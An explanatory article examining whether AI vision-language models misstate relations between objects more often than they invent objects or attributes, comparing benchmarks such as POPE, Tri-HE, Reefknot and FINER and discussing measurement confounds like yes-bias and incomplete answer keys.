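# Are relational claims harder to keep truthful than claims about single entities?

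## What is a relational claim, and what would make it harder?

Artificial intelligence models that answer questions, write articles or describe pictures sometimes make false claims. Researchers call output a hallucination when the picture, the source text or the known facts do not support it. A model can mention a thing that does not exist, give a real thing a property it lacks, or name two real things correctly but state a false relation between them. Some researchers report that models make this last mistake, a false relational claim, more often than the other two.

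Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "harder" means, and it can mean at least three things. Tests of relations also usually differ from tests of objects in ways other than their subject.

### Existence, attribute and relation

A photograph shows a man blowing out the candles on a white cake. "There is a cake in the picture" is an existence claim, which is true if one entity, the cake, is present. "The cake is white" is an attribute claim, which gives a single entity a property such as a colour, number or size. "The man is blowing out the candles" is a relational claim, which links two entities. Researchers often write such a claim as a triple, (man, blowing out, candles). In the same notation, the attribute claim is a pair, (cake, white), and the existence claim is just (cake).

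A factual sentence can be divided in the same way. "Lionel Messi, born on 24 June 1987, played for Paris Saint-Germain" contains the triple (Messi, played for, Paris Saint-Germain) and an attribute, Messi's date of birth. It also implies existence claims, such as "there is a club called Paris Saint-Germain". If a model invented a club and said Messi played for it, its relational claim would contain a false existence claim.

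Because of this nesting, anyone who sorts errors must decide how to count a relation that involves an object that isn't there. *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a standard test set) for image descriptions, counts a wrong attribute or relation only when the objects concerned are in the image. Jiang, Ye and colleagues found that models also make errors that their other categories miss, such as describing a kangaroo that hops and forages near some zebras in a picture with no kangaroo. They call this an event hallucination and give it its own class. A looser scheme would count the kangaroo as one false object and at least one false relation.

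Benchmarks also differ in what they count as an attribute and what they count as a relation. Jiang and colleagues treat position as an attribute of an object, but "on top of" and "beside" as relations. *VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats "a bed is on the left side of the image" as relational, although it names only one object. It puts counting under attributes and size comparisons under relations. It also accepts a relation stated from either end, so if a bed is to the left of a table, "the table is to the right of the bed" is also correct. These choices are all defensible, but a model that is poor at positions will look poor at attributes under one scheme and poor at relations under another.

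### Putting questions to a model about a picture

Much of the evidence on relational claims comes from vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They join an image encoder to a language model. Developers first train the two separately, then align them on captioned images, then train the combined model on instructions and questions about images.

CHAIR, an early measure of hallucination in these models, is the share of objects mentioned in a caption that are absent from the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found it unstable. The CHAIR score of one model, LLaVA, rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for a brief description instead of a short caption. They proposed asking the model questions like "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of parsing its captions. Their benchmark,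 POPE, has become the standard test of existence claims.

POPE uses 500 photographs from COCO, a public image collection in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, by how common they are in the whole collection, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last method, which they called adversarial, is the hardest because a refrigerator is likely in a kitchen even when the picture doesn't show one. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tried, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly with random absent objects, 81.4% with common ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. The questions about present objects were the same throughout, so nearly all of this 14-point drop comes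 from the choice of absent objects.

Questions about relations take the same form ("Is the dog to the left of the cat?"), but a list of objects is not enough to answer them. Researchers instead use a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image, their attributes, and the relations between them. Two widely used image collections, Visual Genome and GQA, come with scene graphs.

### The bias towards "yes"

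Yes/no questions are easy to mark, but models are known to answer "yes" too often. Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" between 95% and 100% of the time. One of them, MultiModal-GPT, answered "yes" for every object that was present and almost every object that was absent, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as random guessing.

The bias matters here because it is stronger for some types of claim than for others. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured the yes-rate, the share of answers that are "yes", of LLaVA-1.5 7B on several tests in which half the correct answers are "yes". The rate was 53% on POPE, 92% on SugarCrepe, where the model must judge captions that differ in one small respect, and 95% on Winoground, where two captions use the same words in a different order and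 so often differ only in who does what to whom. The model's accuracy on Winoground was 53%. Its paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which it judged both a true claim and its false twin correctly, was 7%. Random guessing would score 25% on this measure, and always answering "yes" would score zero.

Such a result could mean that the model cannot tell the captions apart, or that it can to some extent but almost always answers "yes" anyway. Chan and colleagues offer some evidence that the answering habit contributes. In the last quarter of the model's layers, they moved the attention given to the fixed text before the image to the image and the question. Without any new training, this raised paired accuracy on Winoground to 19.5% and lowered the yes-rate to 75%. That accuracy is still worse than random guessing, so the habit is unlikely to be the only cause.

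Stronger models have shown the same pattern on relations. *MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of about 22,500 questions on spatial, action and comparative relations. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 59% of its spatial questions about real photographs. The model accepted 98% of the true statements. Half the statements were true, so it must also have accepted about 80% of the false ones.

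Newer models no longer show the extreme version of the bias on plain existence questions. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) ran 17 newer open-weight models on POPE and found that they answered "yes" between about 40% and 58% of the time. The bias seems to persist on finer distinctions. According to *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL still lean towards "yes" on paired questions from the NaturalBench benchmark, even where the answer is "no". The bias is not general to language models, since *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of text-only models in several languages, found no systematic tendency to agree.

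A measured yes-rate can also be partly an artefact. Some evaluation code never reads the model's written answer and instead compares the scores the model gives to two vocabulary entries, "yes" and "no". Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, showed that LLaVA-1.5 never produces either entry when it answers POPE questions. It always produces capitalised entries with a space in front. On the adversarial questions, comparing the wrong pair gave a yes-rate of 76% and an accuracy of 70%. When the right entries were included, the same answers gave a yes-rate of 45% and an accuracy of 83%. Jayakumar and Thilak could not establish whether any published result rests on the faulty reading, because none of the six papers they surveyed states how it read off the answers.

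### Three ways to count

Even if a test has none of these defects and every claim is marked correctly, people who ask whether relational claims are harder may mean any of three quantities. The first is the error rate per claim, which is the fraction of a model's relational claims that are false. The second is the share of all errors that are relational. The third is the error rate among the remaining claims after excluding every claim that involves a missing entity.

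An example with invented figures shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a model describes some pictures and makes 1,000 claims in all.

| | Existence | Attribute | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| False claims | 60 | 47 | 56 |
| Error rate per claim | 10% | 23.5% | 28% |
| Share of all 163 errors | 37% | 29% | 34% |
| Claims whose entities are all present | – | 180 | 160 |
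| False claims among these | – | 27 | 16 |
| Error rate once the entities are right | – | 15% | 10% |

Per claim, relations come out worst. Counted as a share of errors, existence claims do, simply because the model makes three times as many of them. Once the entities are right, attributes are worst and relations look fairly healthy: of the 56 false relational claims, 40 were false because one of the two objects was not there at all. (Existence claims have no entry in the last rows, as there is no earlier step for the model to have got right.)

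The error rate per claim is the right figure for someone about to rely on a relational statement, because it makes no difference to them why the statement is false. The error rate among claims whose entities are right comes closest to measuring whether models have particular trouble with relations. The relational share of all errors is a poor guide to difficulty because it also depends on how many relational claims a model makes. If the imaginary model made twice as many relational claims and was just as reliable on each, their share of the errors would rise from 34% to 51%.

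In practice, the shares of different error types change with how much a model writes. Jiang and colleagues had models describe 5,000 COCO images and used GPT-4 to classify the mistakes. Event hallucinations made up a markedly larger share of the mistakes in longer descriptions, so the other types together made up a smaller share, whether or not their rates fell.

In *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) use a mixed measure, counting a relation as wrong only when both objects are present but dividing by all the triples in the answer. In the invented example, this would give 16 out of 200, or 8%, which is lower than either rate in the table.

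### Why some gap is to be expected

A relational claim has more places to go wrong than an existence claim. Say that a model gets each part of a triple right 95% of the time, and that a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. The whole triple is then right with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857,

or about 86% of the time. In other words the model misstates about 14% of its relational claims but only 5% of its existence claims, and yet by construction the link is no harder for it than the objects are. In general, a claim with *n* parts that are each right with probability *p* is wholly right with probability *p* to the power *n*. When errors are rare, the error rate of the whole is close to *n* times that of a part. A better model therefore shows a smaller gap in percentage points but about the same ratio: at 99% per part, the triple fails 3% of the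 time against 1% for a single object.

Independence is a convenient assumption but probably false, because mistakes tend to cluster in dark, crowded or unusual pictures. If the three kinds of mistake always fell on the same triples, 95% of triples would be right and the gap would vanish. If they never fell on the same triple, 85% would be right. The 86% that independence gives is near the low end of that range, so it is better treated as a rough baseline than as a prediction.

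Even a rough baseline shows how large a gap must be before it needs explaining. If a model invents 5% of its objects and gets 75% of its triples right, both objects will be present about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so the link is right in only about 83% of those cases (0.75 ÷ 0.9025). That would be evidence of trouble with relations, whereas a total of 86% would not, because the link would then be right about as often as each object.

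The calculation applies to free writing, where the model has to supply every part of the claim. It does not apply to most yes/no tests, because the question names both entities, and if both are in the image, only the link between them is in doubt. These tests come closer to measuring the error rate once the entities are right, so a gap between relational and single-entity claims on such a test is harder to explain by the number of parts.

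### What else distorts a comparison

Accuracy scores from different question formats are comparable only after correcting for guessing. Random guessing scores 50% on balanced yes/no questions, 25% on multiple choice with four options, 25% on pairs of yes/no questions where both answers must be right, and close to zero on free writing. The usual correction is (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). A model with 60% on yes/no questions about objects and 45% on four-option questions about relations has corrected scores of 0.20 and 0.27, so it does better on relations relative to chance, even though its raw accuracy is lower.

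The form of the question can also change which type of claim a model gets right more often, even on the same benchmark. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests models on pictures that go against common sense. On its yes/no questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% on attributes and 90% on relations. On its multiple-choice questions, it scored 84% on attributes and 82% on relations. Both gaps are too small to rely on.

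The difficulty of a relational test also depends on how plausible its false alternatives are. POPE showed how much this matters for objects, and relations are more vulnerable because it is very easy to write an absurd one. Nie and colleagues criticize two earlier benchmarks for making false statements by swapping words at random, which produced examples such as a man riding a shirt or grass eating a horse. A language model can reject these without looking at the picture. For MMRel they therefore chose false actions that fit the objects, such as "man bakes cake" where the true statement is "man eats cake". There is good reason to worry that models answer without looking. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced pictures with black rectangles and tested nine open-weight models on 1,000 questions each. In 18.6% of cases the model registered that the image was blank, yet the probabilities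 it gave to possible answers hardly changed. A test with absurd false relations will make relations look easy, and comparing it with an existence test that uses adversarial objects will reveal very little about which kind of claim is harder.

It also matters how much a single question tests. "Is the blue bird to the right of the yellow bird?" tests both colour and position, and a wrong answer could come from either. Nie and colleagues left attributes out of MMRel for this reason. Jiang and colleagues instead show the model an entire caption with one kind of error planted in it and ask whether the caption fits the image. To answer well, the model has to check the whole caption, including the unaltered parts.

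Another problem is that the scene graph used as an answer key is incomplete. If a model mentions something the scene graph lacks, a strict marker will call it a hallucination, even when it is plainly in the image. Even object lists have gaps. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in Pascal VOC, an older image collection, were objects that nobody had annotated, many of them small. Relations must have more gaps because there are so many more of them. Ten objects make 90 ordered pairs, and each pair can stand in several relations at once. No annotator writes all of these down, and Wu and colleagues discarded GQA images with sparse scene graphs for this reason. As a result, true relational claims are probably recorded as errors, which would make relations seem harder than they are.

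Errors in the answer key can also lower the existence scores in this comparison. Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE's labels by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% debatable. A model that identified every object correctly would still lose about 5.5 points to the wrong labels, so some of the existence errors in older results were the annotators' mistakes. POPE also has little room left to tell good models apart, because many now get over 90% right on both halves of the corrected test.

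Some relations have no single right answer. People will agree on whether a cup is on a table, but they can reasonably disagree on whether it is near the plate. Nie and colleagues kept only "left", "right", "on/over" and "under" as spatial relations, arguing that words like "around" and "next to" do not specify where things are. This makes the test less ambiguous but also narrower, since people often use vague relations. Nie and colleagues object to an even narrower benchmark, AMBER, because it reduces relations to whether two things touch.

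Finally, a model can avoid errors by saying less. Qiu and colleagues score both coverage, how much of the picture a description captures, and faithfulness, how much of the description is true. They found that some models achieve accuracy by giving very sparse descriptions. InstructBLIP did well in the CHAIR tests with captions of about eight words, while LLaVA wrote 64 or more. Such short captions have little room for relations, so a model's error rate per relational claim would be based on a few safe statements. It would be a poor guide to how the model would do if it had to describe who is doing what.

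Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, report hallucination rates by type for a range of systems. GPT-5.2 had rates of 14.5% on existence questions, 23.3% on attributes and 28.5% on relations, and Gemini 3 Pro had 22.0%, 26.0% and 37.0%. Both did worst on relations, as we would expect if relational claims are harder to keep truthful. But Zhou and colleagues took their questions from several earlier benchmarks, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the sources used for each type. They also note that the metric behind these rates can penalise wordy answers, and that measures which check an answer claim by claim put Gemini much closer to GPT. Some models also show a different order. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B did worst on attributes, with 46% against 36% for relations. The results are suggestive, but showing that relations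 themselves are harder would take questions matched across types.

### Two meanings of "entity error"

Research on images and research on text use some of the same terms for different mistakes, and this has probably caused more confusion than any of the measurement problems. In image research, an object or entity error normally means that the model mentioned something that is not in the picture, such as writing "cake" when there is no cake.

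In work on text, an entity error usually involves an entity that exists but is in the wrong place. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, define an entity error as one where replacing a single wrong entity would make the sentence true. Their example is a sentence that gives Messi's birthday as 12 June instead of 24 June (they count dates as entities). They have a separate class for things that do not exist, such as a "famous airplane kick" of Messi's, and another for wrong verbs or prepositions, such as a sentence saying that Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain when the club acquired him. Their breakdown by type gives shares of all errors, not rates per claim.

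In the sentence "Messi played for Chelsea", the player and the club are both real, but the link between them is false. Under the text scheme, this is an entity error, because replacing "Chelsea" with "Barcelona" would repair it. Suppose an image shows a man holding a plate, with a knife also in view, and the caption says he is holding the knife. Someone who works on images would call this a relation error, though it has the same structure as the error about Messi. A finding that entity errors are the most common kind in written answers is therefore compatible with a finding that models misstate relations more often than they invent objects.

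A club that never existed is an invented entity. Naming Chelsea instead of Barcelona is a wrong-entity error. "Messi acquired Paris Saint-Germain" is a wrong-relation error, because the entities are right but the verb is wrong. Wrong-entity and wrong-relation errors both make a relational claim false even though everything named in it exists.

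## Do vision-language models misstate relations more often than they invent objects?

Most of the vision-language models that researchers tested in 2023 and 2024 misstated relations more often than they invented objects. The gap was only a few points on the most direct count, but it is much wider after adjusting for the two objects and one relation in each triple. Stronger models have a smaller gap, and in a test published in March 2026, one of them had none on one of two sets of pictures.

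### Counting both errors in the same answers

The fairest comparison sorts the errors in models' free-form answers, because the objects and relations then come from the same images and sentences. Wu and colleagues built the Tri-HE benchmark for this purpose from 300 GQA images, each with a scene graph of at least five relations. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, wrote questions that require some inference, such as what season the clothes in a street scene suggest. Three annotators discarded the bad questions, leaving 1,226.

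Each model answers in its own words. GPT-4 then breaks the answer into triples and checks whether each one appears in the scene graph or follows from it. It labels each failed triple as either an object error or a relation error, never both, so the object rate and the relation rate add up to the total.

LLaVA-1.5 got an object wrong in 18.6% of its triples and the relation wrong in 22.0%. Four of the other six models also got relations wrong more often than objects, by two to five percentage points. MiniGPT-4 (28.3% for objects, 25.3% for relations) and LLaMA-3.2 (22.3% and 17.9%) got objects wrong more often.

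Wu and colleagues conclude that relations are the more serious problem. Their data support this more strongly than the small margins suggest, because a triple has two objects that can be wrong, and its relation counts as wrong only if both objects are right. Of every 100 triples from LLaVA-1.5, about 81 had the right objects, and 22 of those had the wrong relation, or about 27%. If mistakes in the two objects are independent, a single object was wrong only about 10% of the time (0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81). Wu and colleagues do not report the 27% and 10% figures, which are rough estimates from the published averages, as are the last two columns of this table.

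| Model | Wrong object (% of triples) | Wrong relation (% of triples) | Single object wrong (estimate) | Relation wrong when both objects are right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.3 | 25.3 | 15% | 35% |
| InstructBLIP | 22.2 | 24.5 | 12% | 31% |
| LLaVA | 19.9 | 22.5 | 10% | 28% |
| Shikra | 18.6 | 23.7 | 10% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.6 | 22.0 | 10% | 27% |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 22.3 | 17.9 | 12% | 23% |
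| InternLM-XComposer2 | 18.3 | 20.6 | 10% | 25% |

By this count, all seven models do worse on relations than on objects, including the two that seemed to be exceptions. This holds even if errors on the two objects are not independent. If LLaVA-1.5 always got both objects wrong or neither, each would be wrong 18.6% of the time, still well below its 27% error rate on relations. The same is true of the other models, though only narrowly for LLaMA-3.2 (22.3% against 23.0%).

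The gaps in the answer key are a bigger worry. Tri-HE's scene graphs hold only 19 triples on average. GPT-4 can infer some of the missing ones, but it works from text without the picture, so it probably rejects some true relations. The object count has problems too. Wu and colleagues' examples of object errors include a model's description of a location as a popular spot for socializing, which is a doubtful inference about a place rather than an invented object such as a cake.

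Wu and colleagues also define a kind of mistake that they do not count as hallucination, in which both objects and the relation appear somewhere in the picture but do not belong together. For example, a man is holding a plate, but the model's description has him holding the knife beside it. GPT-4's instructions include no category for these mistakes, so it must have put them under one of the other labels, most likely the relation label.

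### A different judge reverses the order

Wu and colleagues switched to Llama-3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta, after OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4 they had been using as a judge. They evaluated four models with Llama-3.3, and all four had more object errors than relation errors. Both judges evaluated InternLM-XComposer2. Its object error rate hardly changed (18.3% with GPT-4, 19.3% with Llama-3.3), but its relation error rate dropped from 20.6% to 12.5%.

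Repeating the estimate with these figures gives a much smaller gap. InternLM-XComposer2 gets the relation wrong in about 15% of the triples whose objects are right, and gets a single object wrong about 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from 2025, the two figures are 16% and 14%.

Human ratings give some reason to trust GPT-4 more. Wu and colleagues had people rate hallucination in answers to questions about 20 images on a five-point scale. For InternLM-XComposer2, the correlation with these ratings was 0.72 when GPT-4 judged the answers triple by triple and 0.53 when Llama-3.3 did. GPT-4 also agreed better with people when it judged by triple than when it judged by sentence. This held for all seven models compared, and for LLaVA the correlation was 0.81 by triple and 0.66 by sentence. But the raters scored each answer as a whole and did not say whether the errors were in objects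 or relations, so their agreement with GPT-4 supports its total error count more than its split between the two.

In a further analysis of the Tri-HE results, Wu and colleagues ranked the pairs of objects in each model's answers by how often each pair came up. All six models analysed had a lower rate of relation errors on the most frequent fifth of pairs. The rate fell from 22.0% to 18.4% for LLaVA-1.5, but only from 23.7% to 22.5% for Shikra. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned how familiar things usually relate. That may be so, but it leaves most of the errors unexplained, since the rate is still around 20% on the most frequent pairs.

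GPT-4V, tested on only 25 of the images, invented objects slightly more often than InternLM-XComposer2 but misstated relations much less often, and it had the lowest total of all the models. With so few images, this is only weak evidence that relation errors fall faster than object errors as models improve, but later tests with more questions suggest the same.

### Relations compared with attributes

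Existence claims may be unusually easy, in which case any claim that goes beyond existence would seem hard by comparison, whether or not it involved a relation. Attribute claims are a useful check on this because they go beyond existence but concern only one object.

*H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) added questions about colour, material and shape to POPE's questions about whether objects exist, and tested three models of the 2023 generation. When the false objects and attributes were chosen at random, LLaVA answered 81% of the object questions and 67% of the attribute questions correctly, and InstructBLIP answered 86% and 72%. When they were chosen because they often co-occur with the true ones, the gap narrowed to about 10 points for LLaVA and 8 for InstructBLIP. The third model, mPLUG-Owl, did slightly better on attributes than on objects, but its scores are not very informative because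 it said "yes" to more than 90% of the object questions.

Pham and Schott also asked about false attributes that belonged to something else in the same picture, such as whether a road sign was green when the green thing was a tree. InstructBLIP's attribute score fell to 64%. Errors like this are failures of binding, the ability to keep track of which property or role belongs to which entity. The road sign question involves no relation, but the error is much like that of a caption that has the right people and the right action but swaps who does what.

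Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) found attributes and relations about equally hard for LLaVA in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. On yes/no questions written from Visual Genome scene graphs, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65% on attributes and 68% on relations, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 56% on both. Both models scored between 84% and 91% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. POPE uses different pictures, so it is uncertain how much harder attributes and relations are than objects.

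GPT-4V showed a different pattern in *FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *FIHA* used fixed rules to turn the captions of COCO images into yes/no questions, and scored the answers by F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. GPT-4V scored 88.6 on objects, 79.8 on attributes and 58.3 on relations. Most of the 30-point drop from objects to relations was between attributes and relations.

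The scoring rule used by Yan and colleagues accounts for some of the gap. They arrange the questions in trees, with the existence of an object at the root and questions about its attributes and relations below. If a model gets the root wrong, all its answers below count as wrong, even the correct ones. The relation score therefore includes errors about objects. Yan and colleagues report that the rule lowered GPT-4V's overall F1 by 8.4%, so it is unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gap. They also added many false statements, which lowers the score of any model that leans towards "yes". Under the same rule, not every weaker model scored lowest on relations. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.4 on objects, 27.8 on attributes and 44.7 on relations.

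In these older results, accuracy clearly drops from existence claims to anything more detailed, but it drops much less consistently from attributes to relations.

### Where the "nearly 40%" figure comes from

*ChainMPQ* (Wu, Wang and Cai, 2025) states that relation errors account for nearly 40% of all hallucinations in vision-language models, the largest share of the three classes. It cites *Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) for the figure, a benchmark made up entirely of questions about relations.

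Zheng and colleagues took triples from Visual Genome and turned them into about 21,900 questions on 11,084 images. Four experts reviewed the questions over at least three rounds and removed those that a model could answer without looking, such as whether a window is on a wall. Some questions are yes/no, some offer four options, and some are open. Zheng and colleagues also separate positions, such as "behind" or "on", from actions, such as "eating" or "watching". These are the error rates of GPT-4o, the best overall of the 12 models and model sizes they tested:

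| Question format | Positions | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 33% | 26% |
| Four options | 41% | 12% |
| Open | 43% | 49% |

The weakest model, MiniGPT4-v2, got 78% of the four-option position questions wrong. Guessing would give 75%.

Every model did worse on positions than on actions in the four-option questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the captions in training data describe actions but leave out positions that seem too obvious to mention. The wrong options may also contribute, because Zheng and colleagues chose them at random, and a random verb is often absurd for two given objects, while a random preposition is usually possible. On open questions, GPT-4o and several other models did worse on actions than on positions. A smaller language model grades these questions and accepts an answer only if it and the reference answer imply each other. This test is strict for actions,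 which people can describe in many ways.

All of these are error rates on relation questions. Calculating relation errors' share of all hallucinations would also require counting the object and attribute errors in the same answers. The average error rate on Reefknot's yes/no position questions happens to be 37%, so someone may have misread an error rate as a share, though this is a guess.

Tri-HE does let us calculate the share of errors that involve relations, at least among errors that GPT-4 or Llama-3.3 could assign to an object or a relation. With GPT-4 as the judge, relations made up between 44% and 56% of the false triples, depending on the vision-language model. With Llama-3.3, they made up between 31% and 42%. A figure of 40% is therefore not unreasonable, but it depends heavily on the judge. As the previous section explained, such a share is weak evidence about difficulty anyway,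 so it should not be used to argue that relations are harder.

Zheng and colleagues compare error rates on Reefknot, which tests relations, with those on POPE, which tests objects, and conclude that relation hallucination can be more severe. But the two benchmarks use different pictures and different methods for choosing false statements, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from asking about relations.

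### The same test for objects, attributes and relations

*FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes much of this difficulty by asking about objects, attributes and relations in the same format and on the same pictures. It has two sets of questions. The first uses CompreCap, which contains 560 COCO photographs with human-written scene graphs. The second uses DOCCI, which contains 5,000 photographs with long human-written captions, from which Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash extracted the scene graphs.

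Each true question is paired with a false one. If a picture shows a cat and a door frame, the true question is whether the model can see both, and the false one might replace the door frame with a pillar. To test relations, the false question keeps the objects but changes one relation between them. A language model proposes four plausible but wrong replacements for each object, attribute and relation. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then uses the picture to try to pick the true item out of the five. If it confidently picks a wrong one, that item may really be in the picture, so the language model writes a new replacement. In one case, the first replacement for "wall" was "ground", which was plainly visible, and the second was "ceiling".

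Each question has five options. One says "yes" and repeats the description in the question, and the other four say "no" and describe what is there instead. The score is paired accuracy, on which picking options at random would give 4% (1/5 × 1/5). A slightly cleverer guesser who first decides between "yes" and "no" would score 6.25%. These are the results, in per cent:

| | CompreCap: objects | attributes | relations | DOCCI: objects | attributes | relations |
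|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 25.3 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.2 | 62.5 | 30.1 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 36.7 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 75.0 | 72.5 | 49.8 | 58.1 | 54.3 | 41.8 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 74.5 | 68.1 | 47.0 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 41.4 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 77.8 | 78.1 | 66.8 | 62.3 | 64.8 | 54.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.7 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 56.7 |
| People (20 questions of each type) | 92.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 90.0 |

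On CompreCap, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 39 points lower on relations than on objects, and InternVL-3.5-38B scores 11 points lower. Gemini-2.5-Flash scores at least as high on relations as on objects. The gap closes because relation scores improve, with Gemini-2.5-Flash scoring 48 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on relations but less than 7 points higher on objects. Larger models are not reliably better at relations, since the 14-billion-parameter InternVL scores slightly lower on them than the 8-billion-parameter one.

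A CompreCap question can list up to six objects but at most three relations. Going by the published counts, the averages are 3.3 objects and 1.6 relations. A model therefore has more places to look for a false object than for a false relation, yet most models still do better on objects. (Questions about relations also name the objects they connect, but those are always correct.) Attributes are a closer match to relations, because questions about them also average 1.6 items. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 32 points lower on relations than on attributes, and InternVL-3.5-38B scores 11 points lower, so for these two models the trouble with relations goes beyond a general trouble with detail.

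Bad questions are unlikely to be the cause on CompreCap, where people did at least as well on relations as on objects, although 20 questions of each type is a small sample. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which helped filter the false replacements, picked out the true relation 94% of the time and the true object 90%.

The results on DOCCI are less clear. Gemini-2.5-Flash and InternVL-3.5-38B both score 8 points lower on relations than on objects. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B found the true relation in only 83% of cases, compared with 90% for objects, and people also did slightly worse on relations. Some of the relations that Gemini-2.0-Flash extracted may be wrong, and some of the supposedly false ones may be true, so such mistakes could explain part of the 8-point gap. LLaVA-1.6-7B's gap of only 2 points means little because the model scores close to chance on everything.

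Models also seem more likely to accept a false detail when it appears among true ones. In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave InternVL-3.5-14B yes/no questions that each contained exactly one false detail, so the correct answer was always "no". The simplest questions mentioned a single object, and the others added attributes and relations. On the CompreCap pictures, the model correctly answered "no" to about 80% of the simplest questions and about 20% of the most detailed ones. This tendency would make relational claims look worse in any test where they come in longer sentences than existence claims.

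Xiao and colleagues also report scores on AMBER, where a relation means only that two things touch. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 82% on existence and 59% on relations. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84% and 76%, and InternVL-3.5-8B scored 80% on both. On the CompreCap questions, the same InternVL model scored 25 points lower on relations, so whether a model has a gap depends a good deal on how demanding the relations are.

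### How much training can change

If models failed on relations because their image encoders could not detect them, training on better questions should not help much. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a method called FINER-Tuning. They used a language model, Phi-4, to write true and false questions, each with a good and a bad answer, from the captions of another image collection. They then trained models to prefer the good answer using direct preference optimization, a standard technique. The largest training set had 160,000 examples.

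InternVL-3.5-14B's score on the CompreCap relations rose from 47.0% to 71.2%, overtaking the untrained 38-billion-parameter version. Its score on objects rose from 74.5% to 80.0%, so the gap between objects and relations fell from 27 points to 9. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on relations rose less, from 30.1% to 38.3%.

Xiao and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter InternVL on one type of question at a time. Training on relations alone raised its relation score from 49.8% to 66.7% but lowered its object score from 74.2% to 69.2%. Training on objects alone raised the relation score only to 54.2%. Learning to reject false objects helps a little with relations, but most of the improvement requires examples of false relations.

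These gains show that the untrained model was not using all the information it had about relations, but they don't establish an equal improvement in describing relations, because the training questions closely resemble the test questions. On CRPE, a different test of relations, the same training raised InternVL-3.5-14B's score only from 67.2% to 69.0%, and on AMBER's relation questions its score fell from 81.9% to 81.5%. LLaVA-1.6-7B gained 20 points on AMBER's relation questions but lost half a point on CRPE. The models probably learned, in part, how to handle this style of question.

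### Newer models

Scores on relation benchmarks have risen a good deal since 2024. Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, tested three commercial models on selected questions from Reefknot, from MMRel (the benchmark by Nie and colleagues) and from R-Bench, a similar set of yes/no questions. Accuracy on the unaltered images was:

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
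|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, yes/no | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Reefknot, four options | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| MMRel, yes/no | 90% | 91% | 64% |

Models still have the most trouble with positions. On the four-option Reefknot questions, GPT-5.1 answered 74% of those about positions and 95% of those about actions correctly. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had scored 59% and 88% on the full set. Scores have improved, but unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 64% on MMRel, while the other two models scored about 90%.

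Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong or ambiguous labels in the benchmarks. LLaVA-Next 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 80% on R-Bench, the same as GPT-5.1. Bad labels could explain why models that differ so much in ability got the same score.

Shin and colleagues also found that these scores are fragile. When they rotated the MMRel pictures 90 degrees clockwise, GPT-5.1's score dropped from 90% to 59%. They argue that models should correct for the rotation, as people do. But the rotation makes "left of" look like "above", and the answer key still assumes the original orientation. A model that correctly described the rotated picture would lose points, so not all of this drop is hallucination.

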